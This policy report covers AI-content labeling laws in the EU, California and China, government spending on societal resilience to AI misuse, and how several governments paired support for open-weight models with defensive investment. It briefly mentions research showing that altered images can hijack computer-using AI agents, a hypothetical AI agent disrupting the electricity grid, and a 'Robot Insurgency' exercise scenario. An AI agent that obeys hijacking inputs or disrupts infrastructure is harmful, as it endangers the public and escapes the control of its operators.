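| Main rules in force | August 2026 | August 2026 | September 2025 |

In Europe, the duty comes from Article 50 of the AI Act. It took effect on August 2, 2026, but companies had until December 2 to make older systems comply, according to the European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. The Commission had originally proposed a February 2027 deadline for those systems, as CMS's *Digital omnibus on AI* reported. A company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide revenue, whichever is higher. Open-source systems are not exempt from Article 50.

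The code of practice gives companies an approved way to comply. Text was the hardest medium for its drafters. An earlier draft, described in Mondaq's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI Generated Content*, let companies keep fingerprints or logs of their output where a mark would be unreliable, to check later whether a passage came from their system. This works even after someone copies the text into another document, but the company has to keep a record of what its system wrote for users.

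California law requires both watermarks on AI output and proof of authentic content. Under SB 942, passed in 2024 and in force since August 2, 2026, large developers must embed a hidden disclosure in AI-generated images, video and audio, and offer a free tool that checks for it. AB 853 added further duties in 2025. From January 2027, social networks and search engines with more than two million monthly users must look for standard provenance data, show users what they find and, where feasible, avoid deleting it, according to CalMatters' *AB 853* (2025). From 2028, makers of new cameras, phones and voice recorders must add a hidden disclosure to recordings by default, as far as is technically feasible.

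The third law, SB 1000, rewrote the first on September 30, 2026. The enacted text, published by CalMatters (2026), removes a threshold of one million monthly users, so a hobbyist who posts an image generator for Californians to use now has the same basic duties as Google. To make compliance easier, legislators let small developers send users to someone else's checking tool. Morrison Foerster's *California Revamps AI Transparency Requirements* (2026) notes that developers no longer have to offer a visible label.

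China's rules are the broadest. Companies must add visible labels to AI output that could mislead people and put hidden labels in each file's metadata. Social networks must check for the hidden labels and warn users even when they only suspect that a post is AI-made. No one may maliciously remove or forge a label. A user can ask for a copy without the visible label, but the company must then keep a log for at least six months.

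### The dispute over open models in California

The first dispute was over an earlier version of SB 1000, which would have required developers to revoke a user's license within 72 hours of learning that the user had removed the marking. Microsoft's code-hosting site GitHub objected in June 2026, along with Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs, which makes open image generators. They argued that open-source licenses are permanent by design, because programmers won't build on code that someone can take away. They supported the law's aims but preferred the EU's approach, which lets developers of open models tell users about their duties in the documentation.

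Other open-source advocates thought the companies were wrong. Kühn (2026), in *GitHub & other LLM-gen-AI Companies Urge You to Misdirect California Legislature*, called the law good policy on balance. Kühn, who works at the Software Freedom Conservancy, a nonprofit that supports free software, argued that common open-source licenses either let a developer add such terms or already deal with conflicting laws. He also noted that the leading AI systems are not open source in the strict sense.

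Legislators gave the companies most of what they wanted. Developers don't have to monitor anyone, and a developer who learns that an identifiable licensee has disabled the marking can now send a notice and leave the license in place. The licensee has 96 hours to fix the system or stop using it. If the licensee does neither, the developer must report the licensee to the state's attorney general.

The rule for websites that host models, which SB 1000 did not change, may matter more. From January 1, 2027, a site that offers source code or model weights for download may not knowingly make available a system that doesn't place the required disclosures. The Build's *SB 1000 everyone is a covered provider now*, a blog post from August, points out that this rule had covered models from perhaps a dozen large companies, and that removing the user threshold extends it to everyone's models. It predicts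 that cautious hosts will block Californians or demand paperwork from anyone who uploads a model.

The rule's effect on open models depends largely on the words "technically feasible." The law requires a mark that is extremely difficult to remove, which a developer can't make when users control the whole program. The blog gives two possible readings. Either the exception covers open models and the rule hardly affects them, or developers can't legally publish open image generators in California. A court could also accept a model that marks its output by default, even though users can disable the mark. That would preserve most of the rule's benefit, since casual users rarely change the default.

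Under the strict reading, a labeling law would restrict the release of models. The restriction would be weak, because a determined faker could download the same file from a foreign site, while a student in California might lose access. The rule would have little effect on the models at the center of the July dispute over open weights, because they mainly produce text and code, and California does not require disclosure in text.

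### Do companies add the marks, and do people see them?

Before these laws took effect, compliance with voluntary standards was poor. Researchers at Maastricht University examined 50 widely used image generators and found that only 38% marked their output adequately. In 2025 the publication Indicator put 516 AI-made posts on major social networks, which labeled about 30% of them. The Washington Post uploaded an AI-made video with Content Credentials to eight platforms that October. Only YouTube told viewers it wasn't real, and it put the notice in the description, where few people look.

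These results suggest that marks often go to waste because platforms ignore or delete them, which a better watermark would not fix. California's 2027 rule for platforms addresses this problem directly. Enforcement will matter, since required tools were missing two weeks after SB 942 took effect, according to *California's AI labeling law takes effect, testing compliance with missing detection tools* (Gonzalez, 2026). Developers, large platforms and camera makers can owe $5,000 for each day of a violation, which a large company could easily ignore unless the state counted many violations at once.

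The same failures reduce the value of signing. A camera's signature on a photo doesn't help viewers if the social network deletes it, so rules for platforms support both methods.

### Journalists, dissidents and people who need anonymity

A person who films soldiers shooting at a crowd may want everyone to trust the video without anyone learning who recorded it. Content Credentials don't have to include a name, but they can include a location, a device's serial number or an account. Even the time of the recording can help the police identify the person, if they know who was standing on a particular balcony at 3:15. If a phone signs every picture with the same key, officers who seize the phone can connect it to pictures its owner posted anonymously years earlier.

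Engineers can reduce some of these risks. Google's Pixel 10 phone uses a new key for each photo, so nobody can link two photos by their signatures. The C2PA standard lets an editor remove sensitive details, such as a location, and leaves a note that something was removed. The disclosure under California's camera rule includes the manufacturer, device model and time, but not a name or a place. However, it is on by default, so a frightened witness would have to know about the setting and turn it off.

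Human-rights groups such as WITNESS, which trains people to film abuses, have warned that if the public comes to expect signatures, it may dismiss footage from people who can't afford a new phone or who removed the provenance record to protect themselves. Somebody also has to decide which certificates software will trust, and a government with that power could refuse one to an exiled newspaper or require every photographer to show identification first. Public funders could make their support conditional on anonymous signing and independent control of the trusted list.

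Marking AI output also carries privacy risks. California's hidden disclosure includes the time and a unique identifier, which a company could match to an account if it kept records. The law limits what personal information the checking tools may collect or reveal, but a court could still order the company to hand over its other records. In a letter that the committee quotes, the advocacy group Disability Rights California raised the case of people with ALS, which can take away speech. Some of them talk through AI-generated voices, and a label could make their own words look fake and reveal their disability. Legislators exempted systems designed mainly for such uses until 2029.

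### How much public money goes to either method

Mandates cost governments little because companies pay to comply. California's Department of Justice expected SB 1000 to have no significant effect on its budget, according to the state Legislature's analysis of the bill's costs. But this also means that nobody has set aside much money to check whether companies comply.

Public funding for research is small as well. In November 2024, governments and foundations announced more than $11 million for work on the risks of AI-made content, including some for detecting fakes by other means. Part of the American share was to come from USAID, the foreign aid agency that the Trump administration dismantled in 2025. Companies have provided most of the money behind C2PA and SynthID.

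Neither camp has made public funding of signing a priority. The July letter in favor of open weights includes no request for it, and Anthropic's biological and cyber lists cover other problems. It is easy for the camps to agree on signing partly because neither has had to give up anything for it yet.

A useful program would be cheap. Paying $1,000 a year toward signing tools at each of 5,000 local newsrooms would cost a government $5 million a year. The government could also pay independent laboratories to attack commercial watermarks and publish the results, since the companies that sell the watermarks have little reason to advertise failures. It could sign its own announcements so people could check whether an evacuation order came from the authorities. Once California's camera rule takes effect in 2028, manufacturers will pay for signing in new devices, so public money could go to the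 free software that checks signatures and to newsrooms that still use old cameras.

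## What can a government buy to make society more resilient?

Governments can pay for specific services that make society more resilient, such as training staff to run a water plant by hand, a team that freezes stolen money, or specialists on call for an agency under attack. Many of these would cost tens of millions of dollars a year or less. It is harder to show that they work, because few governments track how quickly institutions recover. Britain's grants have funded research that lays some of the groundwork for such services, but not the services themselves.

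### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) offers a useful way to sort these purchases by dividing the path to harm into five steps: a company develops an AI capability, other people get access to it, someone uses it dangerously, a first harm occurs, and wider damage follows. Restrictions on AI models act on the first two steps. Adaptation acts on the later ones, taking as given which models exist and who has them. People can avoid a dangerous use by making it harder or riskier, defend against it so that it fails, or remedy the damage if it succeeds.

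Suppose a criminal clones the voice of a school district's finance director and phones a clerk, asking for an urgent payment of $200,000 to a new supplier. Banks and the district could limit the harm from such fraud without knowing which AI model produced the voice. Banks could help avoid such calls by checking identities well enough that the criminal struggles to open an account for the money. The district could defend itself by making the clerk call the director back on a known number. If the clerk pays anyway, the bank can remedy the damage by freezing the money before the criminal moves it.

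If criminals made 1,000 such calls a year and 10% succeeded, they would steal $20 million. Suppose stricter banks prevent 20% of the calls, callbacks halve the success rate, and freezes recover half of what criminals still steal. The loss falls to $4 million. Freezes alone would save $10 million, but they save only $4 million once the other measures are in place. A government should therefore recalculate the value of the remaining measures after each purchase.

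Bernardi and colleagues want both adaptation and restrictions. They compare this combination to climate policy, where governments cut emissions and also build flood defenses, and they cite an OECD estimate that adaptation receives 27% of climate finance. They recommend that companies release their most advanced models in stages, but like Narayanan and Kapoor, they think adaptation makes limits on open-weight models less necessary.

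They define resilience as the capacity to keep adapting, which means spotting a new risk, choosing a response, carrying it out and checking whether it worked. A town that buys a filter against one kind of attack has adapted to that attack, but it is resilient in this sense only if it has people who can deal with the next one. A budget that covers equipment but no staff would therefore buy little resilience.

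### Incident reports and investigations

Spotting risks requires knowing what has already gone wrong. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, counted over 10,000 AI safety incidents that news outlets had reported since 2014. Journalists rarely hear about failures that a company keeps quiet or that someone catches in time. Aviation handles this better because American pilots can report near misses confidentially to NASA, which has no power to punish them.

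*Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws on nine incident reporting systems in safety-critical industries. The main design choices include who must report, how serious an event has to be, whether reporters can stay anonymous, and what happens afterward. *A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) would have AI companies define incidents in advance, notify a government agency promptly when one occurs, and then improve their security.

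Reporting by AI companies works less well for open-weight models, since developers can't monitor downloaded copies. Banks, hospitals and police would have to report what they see, often without knowing whether the attacker used AI. It would be safer to collect reports of all serious cases and have investigators check a sample of them for AI use.

Someone also has to investigate the worst AI failures. *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (2025), a report by Egan, Michaels and Withers for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), proposes an AI Security Review Board with full-time members and the legal power to demand documents. It would be modeled on the Cyber Safety Review Board, which investigated how Chinese hackers broke into American government email through Microsoft's cloud in 2023. That board blamed a "cascade" of avoidable errors by Microsoft, which had published a mistaken explanation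 of the break-in.

That board completed only three major investigations, because its members worked part-time and companies could refuse to cooperate. The Trump administration dismissed the members in early 2025. Egan and colleagues don't estimate the cost of the replacement board they propose, but elsewhere they put the full cost of a government AI expert at about $342,000 a year. At that rate, a board of 20 would cost about $7 million a year.

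They do price an expansion of the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's AI testing center. It would have 100 staff and a budget of $59.2 million a year, up from the $10 million or less Congress set aside for it in 2024. The money would mostly pay for understanding what AI models can do, which gives defenders warning but does not help a hospital reopen.

### Manual backups and recovery exercises

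In December 2015, hackers cut electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Engineers restored it within hours, largely by driving to substations and closing the switches by hand. They could do this because the equipment still had manual controls and they knew how to use them.

A utility that rebuilds its operations around AI could lose the ability to run them without it. In *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, a RAND paper, Jackson (2026) urges infrastructure operators to keep older or manual ways of working, even though maintaining them costs money. He relies on the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents," which holds that small failures in a complex system with closely dependent parts can combine in ways no designer foresaw, so some accidents will happen despite good safety devices. Manual controls help whether a failure is caused by an attacker, a faulty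 AI agent or a storm. There is a case for subsidizing them, since a blackout costs a town far more than it costs the utility.

Exercises test whether such plans would work. In a tabletop exercise, officials talk through an imagined emergency and decide what each would do. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, held two about AI in 2024 and used them to write a guide to sharing information, according to Egan and colleagues. RAND has rehearsed a more extreme emergency, called the "Robot Insurgency" scenario in *Infinite Potential* by Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues.

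Jackson describes a problem that officials would do well to discuss before an emergency. Firefighters clearly have the authority to cut the power to a burning building, but it is less clear who has the authority to disconnect a data center because an AI agent inside seems to be disrupting the electricity grid. The data center may also run systems for many other customers, perhaps including a hospital, and during an emergency it may be impossible to tell which machines to switch off. He wants data centers to develop ways of isolating a single customer.

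A hospital has to test its backups by restoring its records onto clean machines and timing the process, because talking can't show whether they work. Criminals encrypted the computers of Ireland's health service in May 2021 and handed over the decryption key within a week, but the service didn't recover all its servers until September.

### Fraud response, identity checks and reserve staff

Recovering stolen money depends on speed, because criminals quickly move it through several accounts. An FBI team asks banks to freeze suspicious transfers. In 2023 it handled about 3,000 cases and froze $538 million of the $758 million at stake, or 71%. Victims reported $12.5 billion in losses from internet crime that year, so the team dealt with only a small part of the problem. More staff could handle more cases, though the success rate would probably fall if victims reported those cases later.

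Britain has put more of the cost of fraud on banks. Since October 2024, they have had to reimburse most individuals who are tricked into making a domestic bank transfer, up to £85,000. The victim's bank and the criminal's bank share the cost, which gives both a reason to prevent fraud. Police may still need public money. Lancaster University's *UK law enforcement inadequately equipped to tackle AI-enabled crime* describes a proposal for an AI Crime Taskforce within the National Crime Agency.

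Stricter identity checks can create new dangers, because a website that collects passport scans becomes a target for thieves. A digital wallet reduces this risk. The government signs a set of facts about a person, and the person's phone shows a website only the fact it needs, such as that the person is over 18. With zero-knowledge proofs, two websites can't compare records to find out that they have the same visitor. A 2024 EU law gave member countries until the end of 2026 to offer digital wallets.

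These checks would help more against fake social media accounts than against bank fraud, because banks must already know their customers' names. People could also rent out their verified accounts. A government that issues wallets can refuse one to a critic, so public services and websites should also accept other kinds of proof.

Few towns can justify employing their own emergency specialists. If a town needed ten of them for two weeks once a decade, a permanent team would spend less than 1% of its working time on emergencies. Governments can solve this by funding a shared reserve. The EU has committed €36 million over three years to a Cybersecurity Reserve of private companies that help countries during major attacks. In July 2025 Minnesota's governor sent National Guard specialists to St. Paul after a cyberattack. But a reserve sized for attacks at different times would run short if a flaw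 in widely used software exposed thousands of agencies at once.

### Britain's Systemic AI Safety Grants

In May 2024 the British government announced £8.5 million for research on "systemic AI safety" (*Tech Secretary unveils £8.5 million research funding*). The phrase means protecting society and its infrastructure from AI risks, rather than making the models themselves safer. The AI Security Institute (AISI) later chose 20 projects from over 300 applications (*Strengthening AI resilience*). Each received up to £200,000, so the grants cost at most £4 million. AISI had planned from the start to invite larger proposals afterward.

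Some of the projects could lead directly to useful purchases. A researcher at the University of Nottingham set out to design ways of investigating AI incidents, and Britain's workplace safety agency set out to study AI at hazardous industrial sites. Other projects are harder to describe as resilience. *Examples of systemic AI safety projects* (2024), a guide for applicants, excluded work on AI models themselves, but AISI funded research meant to help AI systems make safer choices.

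*MIP against Agent* (2025), which credits a grant from the program, shows how altered images can hijack AI agents that operate a computer. The Alan Turing Institute received a grant to study AI disinformation after security incidents and published a report on the subject in February 2026. The institute urged the government to prepare a response strategy for such crises, according to *UK urged to develop AI crisis response strategy to counter disinformation* (Horton, 2026). Stockwell, a researcher at the institute, explains in *Riot Starter* (2026) that fakes do particular harm when people want news and little is available. A government could respond by paying for a team that publishes confirmed facts quickly.

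These findings identify weaknesses, but someone still has to pay to fix them. Research can also show which fixes work. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds little evidence on how effective resilience measures are.

### How would anyone know that resilience had improved?

*Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes using indicators of a society's ability to cope with a shock, adjust to future ones and, if necessary, rebuild its institutions. Officials should measure results, such as recovery time and money lost, as well as things that are easy to count, such as trained operators and written plans, because a hospital can have an excellent plan that its staff have not read.

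The table gives rough US prices for four purchases and a result to measure for each. The review board's price is based on the CNAS staffing cost, and the others are based on made-up but plausible wages and quantities.

| Purchase | Yearly price | Result to measure | Do governments collect it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review board with 20 staff | $7 million | How often the same failure recurs | Not consistently |
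| Manual drills at 1,000 water utilities, $20,000 each | $20 million | Hours to restore service by hand | Rarely |
| Fraud desk with 200 staff, $150,000 each | $30 million | Share of stolen money frozen | Yes, for cases the FBI team handles |
| 500 reserve specialists, 20 days each at $1,000 a day | $10 million | Days until an agency works normally | Not consistently |

American utilities already report how long their customers go without power each year, and the FBI publishes reported fraud losses. Other harms are harder to count. CREST's *Estimating the effects on the UK of state information influence and interference* notes that there is no agreed way to measure the harm from foreign disinformation.

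Officials can misread even good data. Suppose criminals commit 90 frauds of $10,000 and 10 of $500,000, for an average loss of $59,000. If a new program stops 80 of the small ones, total losses fall from $5.9 million to $5.1 million, but the average loss per fraud rises to $255,000. Officials who watched only the average would conclude that the program had failed. Similarly, a new reporting system can make incidents seem more common because people report more of them.

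Serious attacks are also too rare to show whether a small program works. If 2% of towns suffer one each year, a program that helps 200 towns would normally expect four attacks a year among them. Halving that would be a great success, but a drop from four to two could easily be luck. Surprise drills provide more data. If more utilities applied for help than the budget could cover, a government could choose among them by lottery, then compare how quickly the funded and unfunded utilities restored service in a drill.

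### Is resilience too vague to agree on?

Almost anyone can endorse resilience, because the word can mean anything from water-plant drills to better military technology. *Assessing Company Contributions to Societal Resilience* (2026) warns that it could become "an empty buzzword." Jackson recommends resilience as a way for a country to outcompete its rivals. The Institute for Progress (IFP) suggests it as one use for the resources that AI companies would redirect if automated AI research became too dangerous. Frelinger and Mueller at RAND describe a resilience strategy that would include ways to counter an enemy's AI-enabled forces, but would neither slow AI development nor try to win the race.

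Naming specific purchases makes "resilience" much less vague. A legislature can vote on $20 million for drills at water plants, and an auditor can check whether they took place. A specific list also reveals disagreements that the general term obscures. Privacy groups might oppose a digital wallet, and AI companies might resist a review board that could demand their documents. The drills are unlikely to offend anyone, but they still compete with everything else in the budget.

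People can agree on what a government should buy and still disagree about whether defenses should replace restrictions. Bernardi and colleagues could support the drills alongside limits on how companies release models, while Narayanan and Kapoor could support them as part of an alternative to nonproliferation. Both groups could support the same budget, but they would disagree if a legislator cited the drills as a reason to reject a licensing bill.

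## Which governments paired support for open models with defensive investment?

The United States, Britain, France, the EU and Singapore all supported both open models and defenses in 2024 and 2025, but none made support for one conditional on funding for the other. An American report of July 2024 came closest. It advised against restricting open weights and called for the government to become much better at detecting and responding to danger, but it came with no budget. A year later, America's AI Action Plan promoted open models in one section and biosecurity in another, and specified no sums for either.

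| Program | Open models | Defense | Public money for defense | Linked? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NTIA report (US, July 2024) | Leave unrestricted for now | Build capacity to monitor and respond | None attached | Yes |
| AI Action Plan (US, July 2025) | Encourage | DNA screening, infrastructure, deepfake evidence, incident response | No sums | No |
| AI Opportunities Action Plan (UK, January 2025) | Little, mostly about sharing government code | Support for the AI Security Institute | Yes, through the institute | No |
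| Current AI (Paris summit, February 2025) | Pay for open data and tools | Not its main purpose | Little or none | No |
| ROOST (Paris summit, February 2025) | Release safety tools as open source | Detect child abuse images and other harmful content | None, private donors | Yes |
| EU programs (2024–2025) | Fund open models, lighten some duties | Emergency cyber help, hospital security | Yes, separately | No |
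| Singapore (2023–2024) | Fund an open model | Detect fakes | Yes, separately | No |

### The American advice of 2024

In his 2023 executive order on AI, President Biden asked the Commerce Department what to do about powerful open-weight models. The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), an agency within the department, answered in *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024). NTIA considered restricting the weights and promoting openness, but recommended leaving the weights available while the government watched for danger and prepared to respond.

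NTIA judged open models by their marginal risk, meaning the danger they add beyond what people can already do with closed models and ordinary tools such as search engines. In 2024 it found too little evidence of added danger to justify restrictions, but it left open the option of imposing them later. It proposed that the government collect evidence, evaluate it, and then act, with limits on access among the possible actions.

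NTIA also admitted that the government lacked the "capacity to monitor and effectively respond" to many of the risks, and made building that capacity a significant part of its advice. It therefore linked openness and preparation deliberately, since a policy of waiting for evidence makes little sense if nobody can gather it.

A restriction imposed after the evidence arrives can't recall copies of a model that people already have. The government would have to rely on defenses such as software repairs and outbreak monitoring, and an advisory report could not pay for those.

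Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, but the government still followed part of NTIA's advice by collecting and evaluating evidence. By August 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) had published evaluations of the Chinese open-weight models DeepSeek V4 Pro and GLM-5.2. It had also assessed Kimi K3's hacking capabilities with Britain's AI Security Institute. The Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026) lists this work but finds no public record of how agencies use the results when they buy AI or protect infrastructure.

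### America's AI Action Plan

The White House published its AI Action Plan on July 23, 2025. The plan, archived in AGORA as *2025 AI Action Plan* (2025), supports open models for the usual commercial and academic reasons and for a geopolitical one, that American open models could become worldwide standards. It leaves it to developers to decide whether to release their models.

Officials told agencies to help create a financial market for computing power, so that startups could buy it for short periods, as traders do with other commodities. They also wanted more computing power for researchers, a new national research plan, and meetings to encourage small businesses to adopt open models. That section included no measures that would directly protect people from misuse.

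The White House proposed its defensive measures in other sections. To strengthen biosecurity, it wanted to require federally funded researchers to buy synthetic DNA only from suppliers that screen orders and customers, and to enforce this rather than rely on voluntary promises. It also wanted suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. For critical infrastructure, it planned a center where companies and agencies could exchange information about AI threats. It proposed better ways to identify deepfake evidence in court, and it told agencies to prepare their emergency teams for AI system failures.

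Officials named an agency for most of these tasks but no sum for any of them, even in the section titled "Invest in Biosecurity." They acknowledged that many owners of critical infrastructure have little money, but offered them information and guidance. A small water utility might learn about a dangerous flaw sooner and still be unable to pay anyone to fix it.

The White House also didn't connect the two subjects. It didn't present biosecurity as a reason why open models were safe to encourage, or tell agencies to strengthen defenses as open models improved. It came closest in a section on testing, where officials wrote that risks in leading American models are probably a preview of what foreign adversaries will have later. Toner's adaptation buffer rests on the same reasoning, which would justify using test results to decide which defenses to build first. But the only tasks listed in that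 section are evaluating models and recruiting people who can do so.

### What each camp liked

Both camps praised parts of the White House's AI Action Plan. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), which favors more oversight of AI, identified several of its proposals in the plan. MacKenzie's *White House Releases AI Action Plan* lists among them investment in biosecurity, protection from synthetic media, incident response, and testing models for national security risks. Anthropic also welcomed the plan's attention to testing and security, but asked for stricter export controls and a law requiring developers to disclose their safety practices.

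The Open Source Initiative's *White House releases AI Action Plan, includes Open Source* focused on the plan's section on open models and listed recommendations for open-source developers to watch. The plan's support for open models surprised some observers. Semafor's *Trump’s AI plan calls for more open-sourcing despite China concerns* (2025) reported that members of the administration worried about China benefiting from shared American knowledge. In *Cyber and National Security Implications of America’s AI Action Plan*, the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, called the attention to cybersecurity one of the plan's most welcome parts.

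Each group could support the plan without accepting anything it disliked. ARI didn't have to endorse open releases to get DNA screening, and open-source advocates didn't have to accept testing of open models before release. Their praise is therefore poor evidence that the two camps agree.

### What happened to the defensive items

The Wilson Center checked the plan's 103 recommendations against public records on August 27, 2026. The administration had completed 7, partly carried out 54, and was working on 9. Public information was not enough to verify the other 33. The audit counts a published document or program as a completed output, so a completed recommendation has not necessarily made anyone safer.

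| Defensive item | Agency named in the plan | What followed by December 2026 | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA screening for federally funded research | None for the requirement itself | Policy issued November 5, 2026 | NIST's work depends on available funds |
| Data sharing among DNA suppliers | White House science office | No mechanism found as of August | None found |
| Center for sharing AI threat information | Homeland Security | A related clearinghouse, Gold Eagle | No specific Treasury request for 2027 |
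| Tests of models for national security risks | CAISI | Several published evaluations | No sum in the plan |
| AI in emergency response | Several, including NIST and CISA | Unclear | No sum in the plan |
| Standards for deepfake evidence | NIST and the Justice Department | Unclear | No sum in the plan |

Progress could be slow even on an inexpensive item such as DNA screening. The May 2025 executive order gave the White House science office 90 days to produce new rules. More than 400 days later, Senator Jon Ossoff still couldn't tell whether the new rules existed, and he asked the office for an answer by July 17 (Ossoff, 2026).

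The policy released in November meets the plan's demand for enforcement. NTI explains that it ties compliance to federal payments under the False Claims Act, which punishes fraud against the government. Approved screening programs will also report flagged orders directly to federal authorities such as the FBI. This should help investigators, but it doesn't give suppliers a way to warn one another, as the plan described. A customer turned away by one company could still try another that doesn't know about the refusal.

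Kevin Esvelt, a biologist at MIT, sees another way around the policy. An attacker might order many pieces from different suppliers, each too short for the screening rule, and join them. Wang reports that Esvelt still welcomed the policy because it makes misuse harder. He expects it to create a lot of work for biosafety officers at universities and laboratories, which would have to pay for their time.

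Agencies later funded other parts of the plan, even though the original text gave no sums. The Wilson Center lists about $1.9 billion offered for electricity transmission, $380 million from the National Science Foundation for automated laboratories, and about $50 million for retraining workers. The audit lists no comparable announcement for the biosecurity items and describes the public evidence on them as thin.

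In August 2026, the Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump administration strengthens biosecurity against potential AI threats* reported that growing fear of AI-enabled biological attacks had led the administration to revive biosecurity work after slashing the departments responsible for it. Rebuilding recently dispersed teams is a poor use of the adaptation buffer, the time available to prepare before a dangerous AI capability becomes widespread.

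### American policy in 2026

The White House focused much more on cyber defense in 2026. On June 2 Trump signed Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. It gave agencies 30 days to start strengthening federal computer systems and to set up a clearinghouse to collect and check software flaws and coordinate repairs. It also directed them to help rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities get security tools, including access to some of the most capable AI models.

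In the same order, Trump asked developers to voluntarily let the government examine their most capable models for up to 30 days before other trusted partners got them. He added that nothing in that section authorized mandatory licensing. The order comes closer to a bargain than the 2025 plan does, because it combines a refusal to require licenses for models with a list of defensive tasks in one document. But it doesn't specifically address open weights, and it provides no new money for the tasks.

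The order told the White House budget office to check whether existing grant programs had funds for AI tools that detect flaws. Any such funds would go to detection, which AI has already made cheap. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that the order relies on existing appropriations, leaving it unclear who would pay for the clearinghouse or for better services to states and towns. The Treasury Department, which leads the clearinghouse, had not specifically requested money for it in the 2027 budget.

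The clearinghouse, named Gold Eagle, opened in July. The White House (2026) said it had already begun to receive and prioritize reports of flaws, using the government's "existing authorities and resources." SecurityWeek's *White House Launches AI-Driven ‘Gold Eagle’ Vulnerability Coordination Initiative* describes a system shared by the volunteers and companies that maintain open-source software and the critical infrastructure operators that use it. If it prevents companies from sending maintainers duplicate reports, it will save time that projects such as PHP badly need, but it doesn't pay for more maintainers.

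On June 5 Trump also signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which directs military and intelligence agencies to adopt AI faster. They may adapt commercial or open-source models, but must ensure that no company can switch off or secretly alter a system they depend on. An open-weight model on the government's own computers would easily meet that condition, which gives the agencies a practical reason to use one. The memorandum describes open models as useful tools but doesn't discuss their spread to attackers.

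Most of the memorandum concerns military and intelligence work rather than protecting hospitals or schools. Its more defensive items include partnerships to protect AI companies from theft and a test range where agencies could try out AI systems. The test range is "subject to the availability of appropriations." Ondrejka (2026), in *The White House Is Right on AI. Now Let Defenders Use It*, warns that the range could become just another study unless Congress and the Pentagon give it owners, deadlines and the power to buy. He is an executive at a company that sells AI software to the military, and he discloses its commercial interest in such ranges.

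Ondrejka also thinks Gold Eagle has not solved the problem Hugging Face had in July, when closed models refused to analyze a break-in. The June order lets the government and developers choose trusted partners for early access. Those partners could include incident responders, but somebody still has to approve them before an attack.

### American and Chinese open models

The White House gave AI companies the details of its voluntary testing framework on August 4. The framework covers closed American models only if they have the most advanced hacking capabilities. It exempts American open-weight models, though they might come under review later if they made a breakthrough, according to Xinhua's *白宫AI审查排除美国开放权重模型* (2026), a report based on American media.

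Exempting open models is odd because developers can't recall them. The best argument for the exemption is that open models trail closed ones by months, so tests of closed models show what open models will soon be able to do. That argument holds only if somebody uses those results to prepare, and it fails if a developer releases the weights of a model more capable than any the government has tested.

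U.S. officials were less friendly to open models from China. According to Axios reporting summarized in *The U.S. May Not Ban Chinese AI* (2026), in July they were considering limits on government purchases, regulatory pressure and cybersecurity warnings, which would discourage American companies from using Chinese models without banning them. In October, Zhou (2026) described a similar mixture in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models*, with more help for American open models and technical barriers to distillation.

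Limits on purchases can protect a government office from a model with a hidden flaw or a foreign bias, but not from a criminal who downloads the same model at home. The office needs patched software and trained staff to defend against such attacks, whichever country's models it uses.

*Nvidia, Palantir, Meta warn about ‘premature restrictions’ of open-weight models* (Chow, 2026) reports that the technology companies that published the July letter on open weights also warned that restrictions could push users toward Chinese systems. This is a good argument against limiting American open models while Chinese ones remain available, but a weaker one against testing both before they can be sold in the United States.

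By the AI Action Plan's first anniversary, companies struggled to predict what the US government would do. The administration had promised to avoid burdensome rules, then cut off access to Anthropic's newest models for more than two weeks in June. Whitford and Dress (2026) wrote in *One year in, US security response tests AI Action Plan* that the White House's handling of security problems had "veered" from the plan and caused uncertainty in the market.

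### Britain

Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 did not set out a policy on open-weight models, though it encouraged public bodies to publish and reuse code. It recommended continued support for the AI Safety Institute, including its research on societal resilience. The government renamed the institute the AI Security Institute (AISI) a month later. Matt Clifford, an entrepreneur who advised the government, wrote the plan's 50 recommendations, which are mainly about computing power, data and getting public services to use AI.

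The institute received roughly £66 million a year in public money, part of which paid for the Systemic AI Safety Grants. It mainly studies what AI models can do and how to make them safer. Biodefense comes under a separate Biological Security Strategy from 2023, so comparing Britain's support for open models with its defenses requires reading several documents by different departments.

AISI's research connected the two subjects more directly. In 2025 the institute worked with EleutherAI to remove text about dangerous biology from the data used to train several small models. The models still lacked knowledge of the subject after up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, and the filtering barely affected their performance on unrelated tasks. The models could still use dangerous information included in a question. The project used public money to make open models safer to release,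 which both camps could support for their own reasons. It doesn't protect against models that other developers have already trained without the filter.

In July 2025 the British government also announced a fellowship, with $1 million from Meta, for engineers to build open-source AI tools for public services. The fellowship supports the use of open models, while the government's own money mostly funds research into their dangers. No British minister presented one kind of funding as a trade for the other.

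### The Paris summit

France hosted an AI summit in Paris in February 2025, where about 60 countries signed a statement that AI should be open, safe and secure, among other things. The United States and Britain did not sign. That wording does not commit the signatories to any particular policy, because each country can still decide what to do if openness and security conflict.

Two organizations launched at the summit had budgets. Current AI began with $400 million in commitments from governments, foundations and companies, and hoped to raise $2.5 billion over five years. It funds AI in the public interest, including open datasets and open-source tools. A dataset of medical records in a minority language could help improve health care, but it wouldn't count as defense against misuse.

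ROOST (Robust Open Online Safety Tools) had $27 million for its first four years. It gives websites free software for finding child sexual abuse material and other harmful content. Small companies could not afford to develop such software themselves. In October 2025, OpenAI worked with ROOST on two open-weight models that check posts against a website's own rules. A website can run the models on its own machines and change the rules without asking a supplier.

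Of these programs, ROOST connects openness and defense most strongly, because its tools protect more people if anyone can use them. But technology companies and foundations funded it, so it is only an example of what a government could fund.

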